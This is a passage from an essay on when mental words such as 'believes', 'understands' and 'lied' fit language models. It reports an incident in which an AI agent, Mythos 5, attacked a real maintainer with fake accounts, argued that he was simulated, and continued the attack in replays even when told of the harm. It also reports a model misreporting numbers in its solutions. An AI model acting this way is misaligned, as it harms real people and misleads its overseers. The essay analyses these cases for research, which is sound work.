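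Mythos 5 is a hard case for the intentional stance. If we assume it believes the maintainer is simulated, we can predict its attacks but not its correct answers. If we assume it believes the maintainer is real and that it doesn't care, we can predict both, but not its strange arguments that the maintainer is a character. A better guess is that the model tends to accept whatever would let it finish the task.

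That is close to what Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning", and they give evidence that this mental term applies. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes have favoured the other side. Mythos 5 also gave such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that the cause lies in the training, but admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

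The intentional stance can also help us assess accusations against models. peralice writes that Fable 5.2 was "lying" about some of its solutions, because it described numbers slightly different from those in its code. We could reject the solutions just because the model "misreported" the numbers. Saying that it "lied" is a bolder prediction, which researchers could test, that its errors will tend to make it look better and will be more common where nobody is likely to check.

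If "believes" is used in Dennett's sense, to mean only that attributing a belief helps us predict a model's behaviour, it implies nothing about the model's activations. Saying that a model believes a statement then gives readers no reason to expect a probe to find that belief or an intervention to remove it.

Loose talk saves time. "Othello-GPT knows the board" is shorter than a description of the probes and interventions behind it, and colleagues who have read the same papers won't misunderstand it. People who haven't read them may. For example, a hospital manager might ask whether a chatbot "remembers" what staff tell it. Lin separates three places where information might be: the model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and records that the company keeps outside the model. Since the weights stay fixed, a technician might say no. But the company may store the conversation and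 use it for later training, which is probably what the manager wanted to know.

### Shanahan's advice and the reply to it

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan asked researchers to remind themselves how the systems work before writing that a model "knows" or "believes" something. If we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in its training text. The model uses the same process to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed.

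Shanahan didn't want to ban mental words. People harmlessly say that a phone thinks it is somewhere else, because nobody takes this literally. But language models are fluent enough that many readers will take such words literally. He also thought it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to a system that can look things up and correct itself than to the bare model.

If we follow this advice strictly, "Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was simulated" becomes "given the transcript so far, text calling the maintainer simulated was probable". The new wording is true and safer, but it doesn't help us predict what the system will do next. A security team needs to know that the fake accounts all served one purpose, and that the system may try another way if the maintainer rejects the code. The team can learn this from "it was trying to get the code accepted", but not from a list of probable tokens.

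The primatologist Frans de Waal made a similar complaint about research on animals. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. His argument from shared ancestry doesn't apply to language models, since they aren't our close relatives as chimpanzees are. But his more general point, that a writer who avoids mental words can also be wrong, still applies.

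Lin finds examples in the policies of academic publishers. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) say that AI tools are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is a strong claim about minds, even though it sounds cautious. It is also hard to defend as a claim about abilities, now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Lin recommends asking which creative or critical tasks the publisher has in mind, and how reliably a particular system performs them. APS also warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That may be true of a model on its own, but it could be that the model was part of a system that searches the literature, and that the author then checked the output.

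Shanahan's advice therefore works better as a check on individual sentences than as a rule about vocabulary. A writer can keep a mental verb that adds a prediction to the plain description, as "trying" does here, and then test that prediction. The plain description is better when the verb adds only the impression of a mind.

### Five steps applied to one claim

Chen and colleagues offer a procedure for making claims about understanding precise enough to check. We can apply it to the AI Security Institute's early statement that it wasn't certain when the agent understood that it was taking real-world action. The word "when" presupposes that the agent understood this at some point, so we need to check whether it ever did.

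1. Specify the system. It was Mythos 5 together with its tools, its internet connection and the summaries of its earlier work, which makes it what Chen and colleagues call an *embedded system*. The summaries matter because the original ones used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words before their experiments, so they studied a better-informed system than the one in the incident.

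2. Specify what the system is supposed to understand. "Real-world action" could mean that the website was real, that the maintainer was a person or that the attack could harm someone. These can come apart. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on the public version of GitHub, the website that hosted the project, but that the situation was "presumably staged". The possibility of harm to a real person matters most here.

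3. Choose a notion of understanding. On an ability-based account, we have to say whether understanding requires correct answers or also appropriate action. On a model-based account, we need an internal state that represents the maintainer as someone the attack could hurt.

4. Compare the claim with the evidence, and narrow it if necessary. The replays provide evidence about answers and actions. They don't establish what Mythos 5's activations represented, and they can't establish that it understood the danger at any particular moment in the original run.

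5. State the claim that remains. In simulated replays with enough accurate information in its summary, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If correct answers are enough for understanding, the model in the replays usually understood the danger. If understanding also requires acting on it, the model did not.
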